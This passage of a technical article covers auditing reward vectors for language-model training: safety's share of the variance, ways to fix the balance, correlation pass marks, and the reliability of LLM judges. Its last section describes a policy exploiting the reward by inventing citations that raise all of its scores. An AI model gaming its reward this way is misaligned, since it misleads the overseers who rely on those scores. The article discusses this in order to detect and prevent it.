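A standard deviation of 0.1 is realistic for safety, because a pass-or-fail check has about that standard deviation when 99% of responses pass. Failing the check lowers a response's total score by one point. If a dangerous answer scores one point higher than a refusal on both helpfulness and correctness, its total is still one point higher, and training makes it more probable.

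The dimension count misses this because correlations don't depend on scale. It would still be 2.76 if the standard deviation of safety were 10. Calculating the participation ratio from the covariance matrix instead gives 1.32, which shows that some dimension dominates but not that safety is the one being outweighed. Bai and colleagues' efficiency measure, at 0.51, has the same limitation, since both numbers would stay the same if safety and concision swapped standard deviations.

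The table shows how some possible remedies would change the shares:

| Remedy | Helpfulness and correctness together | Safety | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 0.24% | 6.0% |
| Merge helpfulness and correctness into their average | 78.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |
| Divide every score by its standard deviation | 66.1% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Merge, then divide | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Take safety out of the sum and make it a constraint | 94.0% | – | 6.0% |

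Merging helpfulness and correctness stops the quality they share from counting twice. It also raises the participation ratio to the maximum, 3 out of 3, even though safety still supplies less than 1% of the variance. Merging also discards the difference between the two scores, which may be the only sign of a confident wrong answer. It is justified only if single-quality pairs show that this difference is mostly noise.

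Rescaling meets the 10% mark, but dividing by 0.1 raises the penalty for a failed safety check from one point to ten, even when the failure is a false alarm. If the developer keeps updating the standard deviation, the penalty also shrinks as failures become more common. When half of all responses fail, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the penalty reaches its minimum of two points, which equals what the dangerous answer gains on the other dimensions. Setting the scale before training and keeping it constant prevents this shrinkage.

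Collecting separating data means finding or writing responses that are helpful but wrong, correct but useless, or compliant with a dangerous request. This is slow, but it is the only one of these remedies that can show whether the correlation of 0.95 comes from the responses or from the scorer. It won't fix the balance by itself. If the developer added dangerous prompts until 20% of responses failed the safety check, the safety score's standard deviation would rise to 0.4, but safety's share would rise to only 3.7%.

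Making safety a constraint prevents high scores on other dimensions from compensating for an unsafe response. For example, the developer can give every response that fails the safety check the same total reward, set below that of any response that passes. The failing totals must be equal because GRPO compares responses within a group. If every response in a group were unsafe and kept its other scores, the most helpful one would get a positive advantage. The developer should then measure how often unsafe responses pass the check instead of safety's share of the variance. The result depends heavily on the check's accuracy, and since a refusal always passes, the training mixture also needs plenty of harmless prompts on which refusing scores badly.

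For this vector, it is probably best to make safety a constraint and keep helpfulness and correctness separate until the single-quality pairs are ready. The developer should then rerun all the tests, because each remedy changes the total.

### Choosing a pass mark

Pass marks are conventions. Henseler and colleagues suggested 0.85 and 0.90 for their ratio, based on earlier literature, and the documentation for the statistics program SmartPLS uses 0.90. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) uses a much stricter mark, a correlation below 0.50 between each pair of its six measures of how well models reason. Only 6 of the 15 pairs met it.

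Rönkkö and Cho found that researchers generally accept correlations below 0.8 and object to those above 0.9, but disagree about values in between. One study accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, while another criticised the overlap between grit and conscientiousness at 0.84. They argue that simulations can't settle the disagreement because the best cut-off depends on how the researchers set up the simulation.

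A developer has an advantage over a psychologist here, because a reward vector has a known use. The mark can depend on whether changing the weights still changes which response wins. Suppose two normally distributed rewards have the same variance, and the developer changes their weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7:

| Correlation between the rewards | Pairs of responses in which the winner changes |
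|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.50 | 14% |
| 0.85 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 4% |

A threshold of 0.85 is arbitrary. A developer who needs the weights to affect at least 10% of comparisons can instead calculate a threshold from that requirement, and others can dispute the requirement.

Running several tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If six independent tests each wrongly reject a sound vector 5% of the time, the vector will fail at least one about 26% of the time. A sensible rule is to repeat a failed test on new prompts before changing the reward, provided the developer adopts the rule before seeing any results.

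### Qualities that belong together

Some dimensions should correlate, and a test that forces their correlation down would make the scores less accurate. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of biological sex and gender identity, which can correlate above 0.99 in a population although they are different concepts. Şenol and colleagues warn that their robustness measure correlates with correctness partly because it counts only questions that a model originally answered correctly.

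Two measures can also have a low correlation when they measure the same thing. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. The two readings correlate at about 0.45, though both measure temperature. Similarly, a penalty for overly long answers and a penalty for overly short ones would look fairly distinct in a reward vector, though both depend only on length.

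A high correlation should lead to further tests, not automatic rejection. If helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.95 on ordinary responses but separate on pairs of responses that differ in only one of the two qualities, the scorer can distinguish them. The developer may then keep both, knowing that the weights will make little difference on most prompts. If the scores don't separate on those pairs, the vector fails the test.

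### When a statistic describes the sample

Correcting a correlation for unreliability requires a reliability figure, which can depend more on the responses than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short science answers with known correct marks and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them against checklists of ten points. Zhu measured reliability with KR-20, a common coefficient of how consistently the checklist points rank the answers.

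KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks on the same 180 answers. A developer who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have concluded that the judge was poor, even though a perfect judge would have scored the same. The two values were so close partly by luck, because the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7, on a related measure, as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

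The choice of reliability figure can decide whether a vector passes. If two scores correlate at 0.50, correcting for a reliability of 0.52 in each raises the correlation to 0.96, a clear failure. Correcting for a reliability of 0.90 raises it only to 0.56, which most developers would accept.

Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient for the correct marks too, and reporting the judge's error rates directly. Here the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points an answer didn't contain and missed 0.1% of the points it did contain. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer can see which points to rewrite.

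The number of dimensions measured also depends on the sample of responses. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in benchmark results across many models appeared to reflect model size. Mixing responses from small and large models could distort an audit in the same way. The responses should therefore come mostly from the policy the developer intends to train, with single-quality pairs added to cover cases this policy rarely produces.

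### Passing and still being exploited

An acceptance test uses responses that exist before training, but during training the policy will produce new ones that score higher. Suppose every score in a vector rises slightly when a response cites a source, and no scorer checks whether the source exists. If few of the test responses cite anything, the dimensions can still be distinct, balanced and stable, so the vector passes. A policy that learns to invent citations will then raise all of its scores.

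Developers can exploit the tests too, perhaps without meaning to. Adding independent noise to each score raises the participation ratio, and dropping difficult prompts can make a vector look more stable. Adjusting a rubric until it passes a particular set of pairs partly fits the rubric to those pairs. Keeping some pairs unseen until the final check reduces this problem, and so does having someone else write them.

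Training can therefore begin once the reward vector passes the battery, but checks should continue during the run. People should read some of the highest-scoring responses, and a judge that is not part of the reward should score a sample of them. If the reward keeps rising while the outside judge's scores fall, the developer should stop the run, even if every test in the battery still passes. The developer can then use responses from that run to make new single-quality pairs for the next audit.
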